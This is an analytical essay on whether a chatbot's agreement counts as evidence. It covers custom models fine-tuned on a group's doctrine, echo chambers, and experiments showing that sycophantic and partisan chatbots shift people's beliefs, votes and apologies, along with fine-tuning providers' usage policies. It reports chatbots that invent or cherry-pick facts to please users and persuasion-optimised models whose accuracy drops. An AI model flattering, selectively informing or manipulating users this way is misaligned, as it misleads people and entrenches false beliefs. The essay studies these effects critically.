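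Section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. In the same section, Wittgenstein argues that no one could check his memory of a train timetable against a mental picture of the page, because the picture is also a memory. Justification, in the translation in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, "consists in appealing to something independent".

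The visitor who asked the chatbot three times was buying three copies of the paper. So is a maker who reads his own opinions in his model's answers. Goldman shows why the copies add nothing by writing the likelihood ratio for two opinions as a product:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Both probabilities in the last fraction are then 1, so a follower's agreement leaves the ratio unchanged. The fraction is still 1 if a follower adopts only 80% or 40% of the guru's opinions, as long as he is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones. A custom model corresponds to the follower, and its maker to the guru.

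A second opinion counts as evidence only if whoever gives it has some chance of noticing mistakes in the first. A second eyewitness has that chance because she also saw the event, and a critical colleague has it because she looks for flaws in the reasoning. The chat model could have caught some of the society's errors before fine-tuning, but training it to give the society's answers makes that less likely on the questions where the society wants support.

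Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's general principle isn't always true and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), illustrates the objection with climate science. Most scientists who accept climate change haven't analysed the data themselves, but they have good reasons for trusting the specialists who did, so their numbers still matter. This doesn't make the custom model's agreement count as evidence, because its maker determined which sources it would rely on by choosing the training data.

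Asking chatbots from several companies is better than asking one chatbot several times, but less so than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge the same items. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from a single provider. Mixing leading closed models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information.

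Agreement can be worthless as evidence when people are chosen for their views, even if they formed those views independently. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks advisers because they believe in it too. Each adviser may have reached that view alone, but the way he picked them guaranteed that they would all agree. Someone who tries a dozen chatbots and keeps the one that shares his opinions has the same problem, even without any fine-tuning.

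### Bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can cut itself off from other views. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear the other side because it has been left out, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, members may hear the other side often but have learned to distrust it.

A custom chatbot that gives only the society's view of recessions creates a bubble, which the visitor may be able to burst by asking an ordinary chatbot the same question. The custom chatbot becomes part of an echo chamber if its makers also teach her to distrust the ordinary one. Adams and Natural News do this when they dismiss ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as mouthpieces for the CIA or drug companies. A reader who believes them expects those chatbots to call vaccines safe whether or not vaccines are safe, so for her their answers have a ratio of 1.

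The echo chamber can even turn disagreement into support. Nguyen describes a cult leader who tells his followers that outsiders will call them lunatics. When outsiders do, the followers trust him more because his prediction came true. Grant's theory that The Architect gives dull answers to unawakened people works similarly.

Conspiracy theories about chatbots also reverse the newspaper mistake, by treating independent sources as copies of one another. Adams's suspicion has a little truth, since the big companies' models share errors. Those shared errors justify giving the models' agreement less weight, but Adams gives it none, while giving his own model's agreement a great deal.

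Nguyen believes he has seen echo chambers form around liberal activism, diets and CrossFit, as well as opposition to vaccines, and he doesn't think they belong to one political side or that their members are stupid. He points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around him. If a member's initial distrust is justified, his reasoning can be nearly sound, so an outsider has to challenge the grounds for that distrust.

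### How a careful reasoner can spiral

Overestimating the ratio for a single answer does limited harm, but over a long conversation the errors can build on one another. Journalists and researchers call the worst cases "AI psychosis" or delusional spiralling, in which a user becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief after talking to a chatbot for days or weeks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could happen to someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

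They simulated a user who starts at 50% on some claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous, which is in fact false. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as she believes it. At 70% confidence in the claim, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false claim.
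3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false claim. They also tested a chatbot that could select facts but not invent them, and a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was.

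| Chatbot | User who assumes it is impartial | User who knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Spirals rise with sycophancy, reaching 50% of conversations | Far fewer, but still above the impartial chatbot's rate at 10% to 50% sycophancy |
| Reports only true facts | Fewer, but above the impartial rate even at 10% sycophancy | Fewer again, but above the impartial rate from 20% sycophancy |

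A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused spirals, but it misled the trusting user less often than one that invented facts to please her. The informed user soon noticed when a chatbot always agreed with her, so the most sycophantic chatbots misled her less than moderately sycophantic ones. Chatbots that selected true facts fooled her more often than those that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect. The paper cites a 2025 estimate that leading models were then sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

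The word "ideal" in the title refers to reasoning, and the trusting user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, as the visitor to the society's website did. The informed user's assumptions are correct, which limits how often she can be misled. When a claim is false, each message multiplies her odds on it by an amount that averages 1, and odds that average 1 can reach 99 to 1 at most one time in 99. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible, her chance of ending up 99% sure of the false claim is therefore at most about 1%. That is much better than 50%, though Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI chief Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

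Chandra and colleagues didn't simulate a chatbot that endorses a doctrine, but we can use their numbers to work out how it would differ from a sycophantic one. Each reported fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a chatbot that always reported facts in favour of its doctrine would take every trusting user from 50% to 99% confidence in it in 12 messages, whatever opinions they voiced. A fully sycophantic chatbot would move half of those users towards the doctrine and half away from it. A user who knew that the doctrinal chatbot reports the same thing whether or not the doctrine is true would stay at 50%.

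In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) give a simple proof of a related result. In their model, the chatbot generates examples as if the user's current hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes them for examples from the real world. The average belief across many users doesn't change. If 1,000 people each start out 30% confident that a claim is true, about 300 eventually become sure that it is true and 700 become sure that it is false, although none of them has learned anything about it. In their experiment with 557 people, an ordinary chatbot also raised confidence without helping people find the truth.

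Other researchers have modeled the conversation more realistically. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the chatbot in a model by Gallacher becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. The single-taxer does something similar when she fine-tunes a model on the answers she liked. *Teacher Knows It Best* itself adds influences from outside the conversation, since few people talk only to a chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) treats belief as something like a ball that can settle in either of two valleys, one of which represents delusion. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), the user's and the chatbot's messages each affect what both will say next, and the effects fade over time.

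All of these are models of people, and their results depend on assumptions the researchers chose. They show that a user doesn't have to be foolish or mentally ill to fall into a spiral, but they can't show how common spirals are.

### Arguments the user can check

A partisan model can still make a good argument. The single-taxers' chatbot might point out a pattern in nineteenth-century land prices that the visitor had never heard of. She can look up the prices and judge the argument for herself, however the chatbot was trained.

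Goldman distinguishes two ways a listener can come to accept a conclusion. She can check the premises and see that they support it, or she can infer from how well the speaker argues that he must be an expert. A custom model can help in the first way. But its skill in arguing is very poor evidence of expertise, because a language model can defend almost anything quickly and fluently. Goldman had already warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

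Even true arguments need a discount if a partisan chose them. In Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the clever arguer may make only true statements but can leave things out. Suppose there are ten studies of land speculation, and each has a 60% chance of supporting the society's claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The chatbot shows the visitor four supporting studies. If she takes them for a fair sample, the ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5, and her belief rises from 30% to 68%. But if the chatbot would show four supporting studies whenever at least four existed, the ratio is only

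P(at least 4 of 10 support it | true) / P(at least 4 of 10 support it | false) = 0.945 / 0.618 ≈ 1.5

Her belief should rise to 40%. If she then finds the other six studies and they all point the other way, it should fall to 16%.

### Inconsistencies in a doctrine

A custom model might also help a group find contradictions in its beliefs. The society's pamphlets argue that land is common property because nobody made it. A member could ask the chatbot whether the same reasoning applies to radio frequencies, which nobody made either. If the answer is yes and she disagrees, she has learned that her principle applies to more than she thought.

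This could be a good use of a language model, because she can check the reasoning herself instead of trusting the answer, but a fine-tuned model is a poor choice for it. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the society's answers, including any that contradict one another. Slocum and colleagues' model with the false law of gravity used the law in some answers and rejected it in others, so a contradiction may also come from the training and not from the doctrine. An unaltered model with the pamphlets in its prompt would probably find more real problems. Even if it found none, the doctrine could still be false, because many false doctrines are consistent.

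### Reporting a tradition

A Catholic assistant's answers can be good evidence of what the Church teaches. If the assistant would give a particular answer 95% of the time when it is the Church's teaching and 5% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the Church teaches it is 19. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the teaching is true has to be estimated separately.

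A believer who trusts the Church may reasonably accept a doctrine as true when a model trained on the catechism states it. Her reason is the Church's authority, and she would have the same reason if she had read the catechism on paper.

### Partisan books and teachers

People have always learned from partisan sources such as pamphlets, and the same rule applies to them as to custom models. A tenth pamphlet from the Single Tax Society should change a reader's view very little unless it contains something new.

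Readers know who wrote a pamphlet, but a chatbot's answer can be mistaken for the verdict of an independent intelligence. Human authors can also change their minds. If a lifelong single-taxer concluded after years of study that the theory of recessions was wrong, her colleagues would have reason to worry. Her earlier support was some evidence for the theory because she could have withdrawn it. Fine-tuning is meant to make such a reversal unlikely.

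Dennis Petri, director of the International Institute for Religious Freedom, makes a similar point in *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (Christian Daily International, July 2026). He says he declined an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot, although he shares many conservative views and thinks they deserve a voice. He calls a worldview that anyone can install with a system prompt "a costume" and says he doesn't need a tool that agrees with him. He wants tools that help him find out when he is wrong, which he says used to be the job of education and Christian discipleship.

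How easily a model takes on a worldview is not evidence for or against that worldview, so Petri's argument is a reason to discount the chatbot's agreement but not a reason to reject conservatism. He also calls the conservative chatbot the same product as one from the faith-technology company Gloo, which he says adjusts its spiritual answers to each user's beliefs. As he describes it, Gloo's chatbot is closer to a sycophantic model than to one trained to endorse a doctrine, but neither kind would give much evidence to a user who already agreed with it.

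### Earning a track record

A custom model could still earn some trust the way Goldman thinks experts can, by making correct predictions that other people can check. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether one happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows even people who can't follow her calculations that she knows something.

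The Single Tax Society could have both its tuned model and the unaltered model predict which regions' house prices will fall next year, and publish the predictions in advance. If the tuned model did clearly better over many predictions, its answers to similar questions would warrant a ratio above 1. The society's moral claim that land belongs to everyone can't be tested this way. Nguyen calls a subject with no such test a "cognitive island", and suggests that morality may be one.

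## What agreeable and partisan chatbots do to people's beliefs

A chatbot's agreement can change what people believe even when it is no evidence for the belief. In the hypothetical calculation, a visitor to the Single Tax Society's website became 96% confident in the society's theory of recessions after three worthless answers. Researchers have now tested slanted and agreeable chatbots on tens of thousands of real people. Most of these experiments used a prompt to make an ordinary model behave this way, and most of the conversations lasted a few minutes.

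The experiments with partisan chatbots are a fair guide to how a custom model might affect an undecided visitor. The member who trained a model on her own opinions already agrees with it, so the experiments with agreeable chatbots fit her case better.

### Agreeable chatbots and political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed gun control with a chatbot that the researchers had told to affirm their view, told to question it, or given no instructions. A control group discussed cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than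 average"*.

People who talked to the agreeable chatbot became more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts caused most of the change in opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

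This result suggests that a dry tone wouldn't make a doctrinal model harmless, since the model may recite one-sided facts without flattering anybody. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports a similar result for ranked-choice voting, a policy that few people know well. The researchers varied the slant of the information and how much the AI flattered the user. The slant had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller one.

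Conlon and Schwardmann's October 2026 experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had a very different result. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, and others decided on their own.

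The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move further apart. When the pair told the chatbot to be much more sycophantic, people converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than those who hadn't used a chatbot.

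This probably happened because people learned something. The chatbot made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and their choices converged more when it gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Even when it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, about 38% of its arguments still went against the person's leaning. A model fine-tuned on the Single Tax Society's answers might offer hardly any opposing arguments.

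The two teams agree about chatbots without instructions. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues' version had no effect on political attitudes. Their results differ for chatbots that researchers deliberately made more agreeable, which hardened opinions on abortion and guns but not decisions about money. People may hold on to political opinions for reasons that don't apply to investments. Confidence may also respond differently from opinions. It rose along with accuracy in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but rose without any gain in accuracy in Batista and Griffiths'.

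### Quarrels and personal advice

Someone who trains a model on her chats may also ask it about her marriage or her colleagues. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had agreed that a post's writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

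The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were about one and a half to three times as large when people only imagined a quarrel and read a single reply.

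In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, the researchers told some people that an AI had written a reply and others that a person had. People trusted the AI less, but who they thought wrote the reply made no clear difference to how much it influenced them. They also rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and often described the chatbots that gave those answers as "objective" or "fair".

These experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so part of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise. The researchers acknowledge this important limitation. A neutral chatbot would have helped, but people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

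Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot made people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. It also didn't make people rate themselves more favourably against the average person, unlike in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more.

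The sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their real-world conversations. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. These effects are small, but they could matter to someone who hears disagreement mainly from her friends.

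It is less clear whether people want this much agreement. When 500 people tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like about as much validation as current chatbots already give.

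### Partisan chatbots and voters

A partisan chatbot argues for its own side to every user, much as a doctrine-endorsing model does. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that a writing assistant with a built-in opinion about social media shifted what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. Two much larger projects appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. People rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Before the 2024 American election, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards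 Trump, as Gabriela Czarnek told Polskie Radio. These effects were about four times as large as those of television advertisements in earlier experiments.

The effects were larger in the other two countries, Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), according to Scientific American. The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points. About 1 in 10 voters switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with 1 in 25 in the United States, according to Myers and Rosenbluth's *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (2025). About a third of the effect on American voters lasted more than a month, according to the journal's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

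These figures mostly describe people who disagreed with the chatbot. People who already supported the candidate it promoted had less room to change their opinions, but some became more willing to vote. The table compares supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot with supporters who talked to the opponent's.

| Supporters of | Difference in stated likelihood of voting (points out of 100) | 95% range |
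|---|---|---|
| Trump | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Harris | +2.1 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | +0.5 | −1.8 to 2.7 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | +1.6 | −0.9 to 4.0 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | +4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | −2.0 | −6.1 to 2.0 |

Only three of the six groups show a clear increase. In the United States, it came mostly from people who weren't already certain to vote. Among them, the stated likelihood of voting was 4.0 points higher for Trump's supporters and 5.2 points higher for Harris's. A chatbot that agrees with its users might therefore affect what they do about a belief more than how strongly they hold it. However, the researchers measured only intentions, not whether anyone voted.

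Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from factual claims. When the researchers told the Canadian chatbot for Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence, the gain in people intending to vote for him fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. The researchers had told all the chatbots to be truthful, but some of their claims were inaccurate. In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning ones, according to an AI fact-checking tool.

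### What training adds to persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether training can make a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. They then compared these people's opinions with those of a control group that hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

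Researchers tried two ways of training open-weight models to persuade. They first fine-tuned models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This increased the persuasive effect by only 0.26 percentage points, which could be chance. They then trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points. It raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

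The Single Tax Society's fine-tuning would be closer to the first method, so it probably wouldn't make the model more persuasive. But the small Llama model already moved people by about 6 points with only general chat training and a prompt telling it which side to take. A model the society could run on a laptop might have a similar effect on an undecided visitor if she argued with it for nine minutes.

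Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on both papers, denies that lies are more compelling than truth. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of good ones. This is a problem for makers who want a chatbot to be both convincing and correct, because the easiest way to make it more convincing tends to add errors.

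### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same technique can also lead people away from false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot responded to the evidence each person found convincing.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, used a similar method on economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Some of these beliefs are more common on the left (rent control is beneficial) and others on the right (tax cuts pay for themselves). Each of the 2,144 American participants discussed one belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. Among those given no warning about bias, agreement with the belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% gave it up completely. The researchers measured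 this straight after the conversation, so the effect may have faded later.

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a University of Maryland study, found that brief, civil rebuttals from a chatbot rarely changed beliefs that people held with great certainty or tied to their party. The result is harder to interpret because the chatbot sometimes drifted from its instructions or made unsupported claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues on chatbots that promote conspiracy beliefs. An operator's instructions largely determine whether a chatbot corrects or confirms a false belief.

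### Knowing that a chatbot is biased

A chatbot can persuade people even when they know it has an agenda. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people formed opinions and divided up a budget with help from a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without knowing which they had. Both biased chatbots moved people toward the chatbot's side, whichever party those people supported. About half noticed the bias, but the chatbot influenced them as much as it influenced those who didn't, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*.

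An explicit warning has more effect. Before the conversation about economics, DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party those participants opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This version reduced persuasion by 28%, and only 22% of the people who saw it gave up the belief completely. People who saw it also wrote and argued more, so they hadn't merely stopped paying attention.

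This is roughly what Adams and Torba tell their audiences about mainstream chatbots. In the experiment, a few sentences of warning removed a little over a quarter of the effect. Years of such warnings from a trusted source might remove more, and they might stop people from using mainstream chatbots at all.

The warning concerned bias against a person's own side. People seem much less troubled by bias in their favour, since Rathje and colleagues' participants saw no bias in a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* reports an experiment in which 970 people found ChatGPT answers that contradicted their views the least credible. Those answers also made people more likely to look for information that supported their views.

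A chatbot's supposed party may have little effect on people's opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them over up to four exchanges. Afterwards, people's positions hardly differed between the groups. People felt warmer towards the other party when a chatbot posing as one of its members agreed with them, but the difference was gone in a survey at least a month later. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether all four versions hardened opinions equally or none did.

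### Reports of delusions

The most serious harm attributed to agreeable chatbots is that they encourage delusions. Cheng and colleagues cite news reports of people who became delusional after long conversations, and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Their experiments, like the others here, measured ordinary opinions and intentions in the general population. Researchers couldn't ethically assign people to a chatbot they expected to cause psychosis.

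Reports of individual cases can still be useful. If a patient's chat logs survive, a psychiatrist can see what the patient believed before the first conversation, which ideas the chatbot introduced and whether it ever disagreed. A good report can show that a chatbot supplied details that became part of a delusion, and it can suggest warning signs, such as sleepless nights spent typing.

A case report can't show how often this happens or whether the patient would have become ill anyway. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may talk to a chatbot all night because she is already ill. Coincidences will also be common. ChatGPT alone has a billion weekly users, as Conlon and Schwardmann note. If 20 in every 100,000 of them developed a psychotic illness each year for unrelated reasons, that would be about 200,000 people, many of whom would have discussed their new beliefs with the chatbot.

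Researchers would get better evidence by comparing how newly ill patients used chatbots before their symptoms began with how similar people who stayed well used them. Custom models deserve particular attention in such studies because some, like Graham and colleagues' food-safety pseudoscience model, barely challenge delusions.

### Models that people train for themselves

No published trial seems to have tested how using a model trained on one's own beliefs affects the person who trained it. The closest is probably *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that followed people who repeatedly used personalised or ordinary models. Several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated use, and personalisation added little, though it did affect how people sought advice and shared information. But the personalised models adapted to their users in general,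 and nobody had trained them to endorse a doctrine.

Custom models probably do little to persuade their users. The single-taxer who trained the model already agrees with it, and Lin and colleagues' chatbots mostly changed the minds of people who didn't already agree with them. Tailoring a model to its user may not add much either. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models information about the user, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average.

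She also knows what went into the model. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect flattery discount it, and in their experiment those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. But the single-taxer would discount her model's agreement only if she thought of her training data as slanted. Adams described his as reality, and a maker who sees her model that way has no reason to discount its answers.

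Custom models that endorse their makers' beliefs seem more likely to entrench people's existing views than to persuade them of new ones. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, and a model trained on a group's literature will supply many such facts. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment with 1,912 people in which conservative summaries of historical events mainly moved readers who already leaned conservative. The increases in willingness to vote suggest that agreement might also make believers more active.

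Repetition could add to this, but it's hard to estimate how much. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Suppose the effect fades at a steady rate and someone has an equally persuasive conversation every week. The total would then level off at

1 / (1 − 0.4^(1/4)) ≈ 4.9

times the effect of a single conversation. This is almost certainly too high, because an argument loses force when a person has heard it before. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, certainty didn't build up at all.

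The biggest effect of a custom model may come from replacing conversations with ordinary chatbots. An ordinary chatbot pulled people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it flattered them. Someone who asks only her own model loses that moderating influence, even if the model never makes her more extreme.

The effects of these chatbots are harder to study because people can choose which ones to use. Most experiments assign people a chatbot at random, so they measure its effect on people who might never have chosen it. The political scientist Ethan Porter told Myers and Rosenbluth that it will be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments. That is an obstacle for a campaign trying to reach its opponents, but not for believers who build chatbots for their own use.

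### A trial that would test this

Researchers could recruit people who already want a custom model and randomly choose who gets one first. The volunteers should come from groups with a range of political and religious doctrines, and some should hold well-supported beliefs. Growing confidence in a true claim may be learning, but a trial that included only false beliefs would make every increase in confidence look like harm.

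All participants would submit their writings at the start. One group would get a model fine-tuned on their own texts, and another would get the same model unaltered. A third would reread their texts without a chatbot, to show whether the model has effects that reading alone doesn't. The rest would wait six months for their model. The researchers would regularly ask how confident participants were in specific claims, including some that later events would prove true or false. They would also ask participants to state the best objection to their own view, and record whether they gave money or time to the cause and how often they talked to people who disagreed. The study should exclude people with a history of psychosis and anyone whose doctrine concerns medical treatment.

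Parts of this design already exist. *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, a registered trial, compares people's predictions when they use an AI with memory, an AI without memory or no AI. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes following 600 to 900 people for six months, some of them using a chatbot instructed to be balanced. Neither study uses models trained on their users' beliefs.

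The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16/d² people. Ibrahim and colleagues' main effects over three weeks were about 0.2, so each group would need

16 / 0.2² = 400 people

and the four groups together would need 1,600. Kim and colleagues lost 18% of their participants in little more than a month, so the researchers should recruit at least 2,000. Fine-tuning 500 small models at 11 cents each would cost $55, a tiny fraction of what it would cost to pay 2,000 people for six months.

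## What providers forbid, check and can enforce

If the Single Tax Society takes its 200 answers about land to a company that sells fine-tuning, the company can refuse the society an account, reject the training file, block the finished model, or shut down the chatbot after launch. Once the society has the weights on its own computer, the company can do little except rely on its contract.

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Google all forbid certain kinds of content and use, but none forbids training a model to hold a particular view.

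### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its services for hate-based violence, for political campaigning or lobbying, or to "manipulate or deceive people". They have no clause on false beliefs about health or science, but an alternative-health group's chatbot could still break the rule against giving personalised advice that requires a licence without a licensed professional involved.

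OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the advocacy is only implied. It bans public campaign chatbots altogether. The society could probably run a chatbot that argues for land taxes in general, but the same chatbot might break the rules if a land tax appeared on the ballot, even if its answers didn't change. A member could still ask ChatGPT to help with a speech she would give herself.

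Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), updated on July 15, goes further on factual claims. It prohibits "demonstrably false information likely to cause public harm", including false claims about public health, elections and scientific consensus. The policy seems meant for the company's own models, and it extends to "any modified version" of them. Customers who fine-tune another developer's model on Tinker must follow both Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) and that developer's terms.

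Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers some of the same subjects, but it prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices only when someone makes them "in order to deceive".

| Subject | OpenAI | Thinking Machines' own models | Other models on Tinker | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred | Bans hate-based violence and harassment | Bans content that promotes hatred or discrimination | Bans uses that promote hatred | Bans hate speech |
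| False health claims | No specific clause | Bans demonstrably false claims likely to cause public harm | General ban on false or deceptive uses | Bans misleading claims meant to deceive |
| Elections | Bans campaigning, lobbying and interference | Bans harmful false claims about electoral processes | Same general ban | Bans misleading claims meant to deceive |
| Manipulation | Bans manipulating or deceiving people | Bans manipulative techniques that impair informed decisions | Same general ban | Bans fraud and other deception |
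| A viewpoint as such | No ban | No ban | No ban, but the company may object to anything | No ban |

The difference between Thinking Machines' rule and Google's would matter for a model like Enoch. The claim that COVID vaccines contain graphene oxide is false and concerns public health, so Thinking Machines could probably act on it. Google's rule might not apply if Adams sincerely believes it.

Both rules are hard to apply. Google would have to work out what a customer believes, and Thinking Machines has to decide what is demonstrably false. That is easy for claims about graphene oxide but harder when a tenants' group's chatbot tells users that rent control is beneficial, which most academic economists reject. Someone would have to decide whether the economists' view is a scientific consensus and whether disputing it harms the public. The claim that land belongs to everyone is a moral one,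 so it seems to fall outside both rules.

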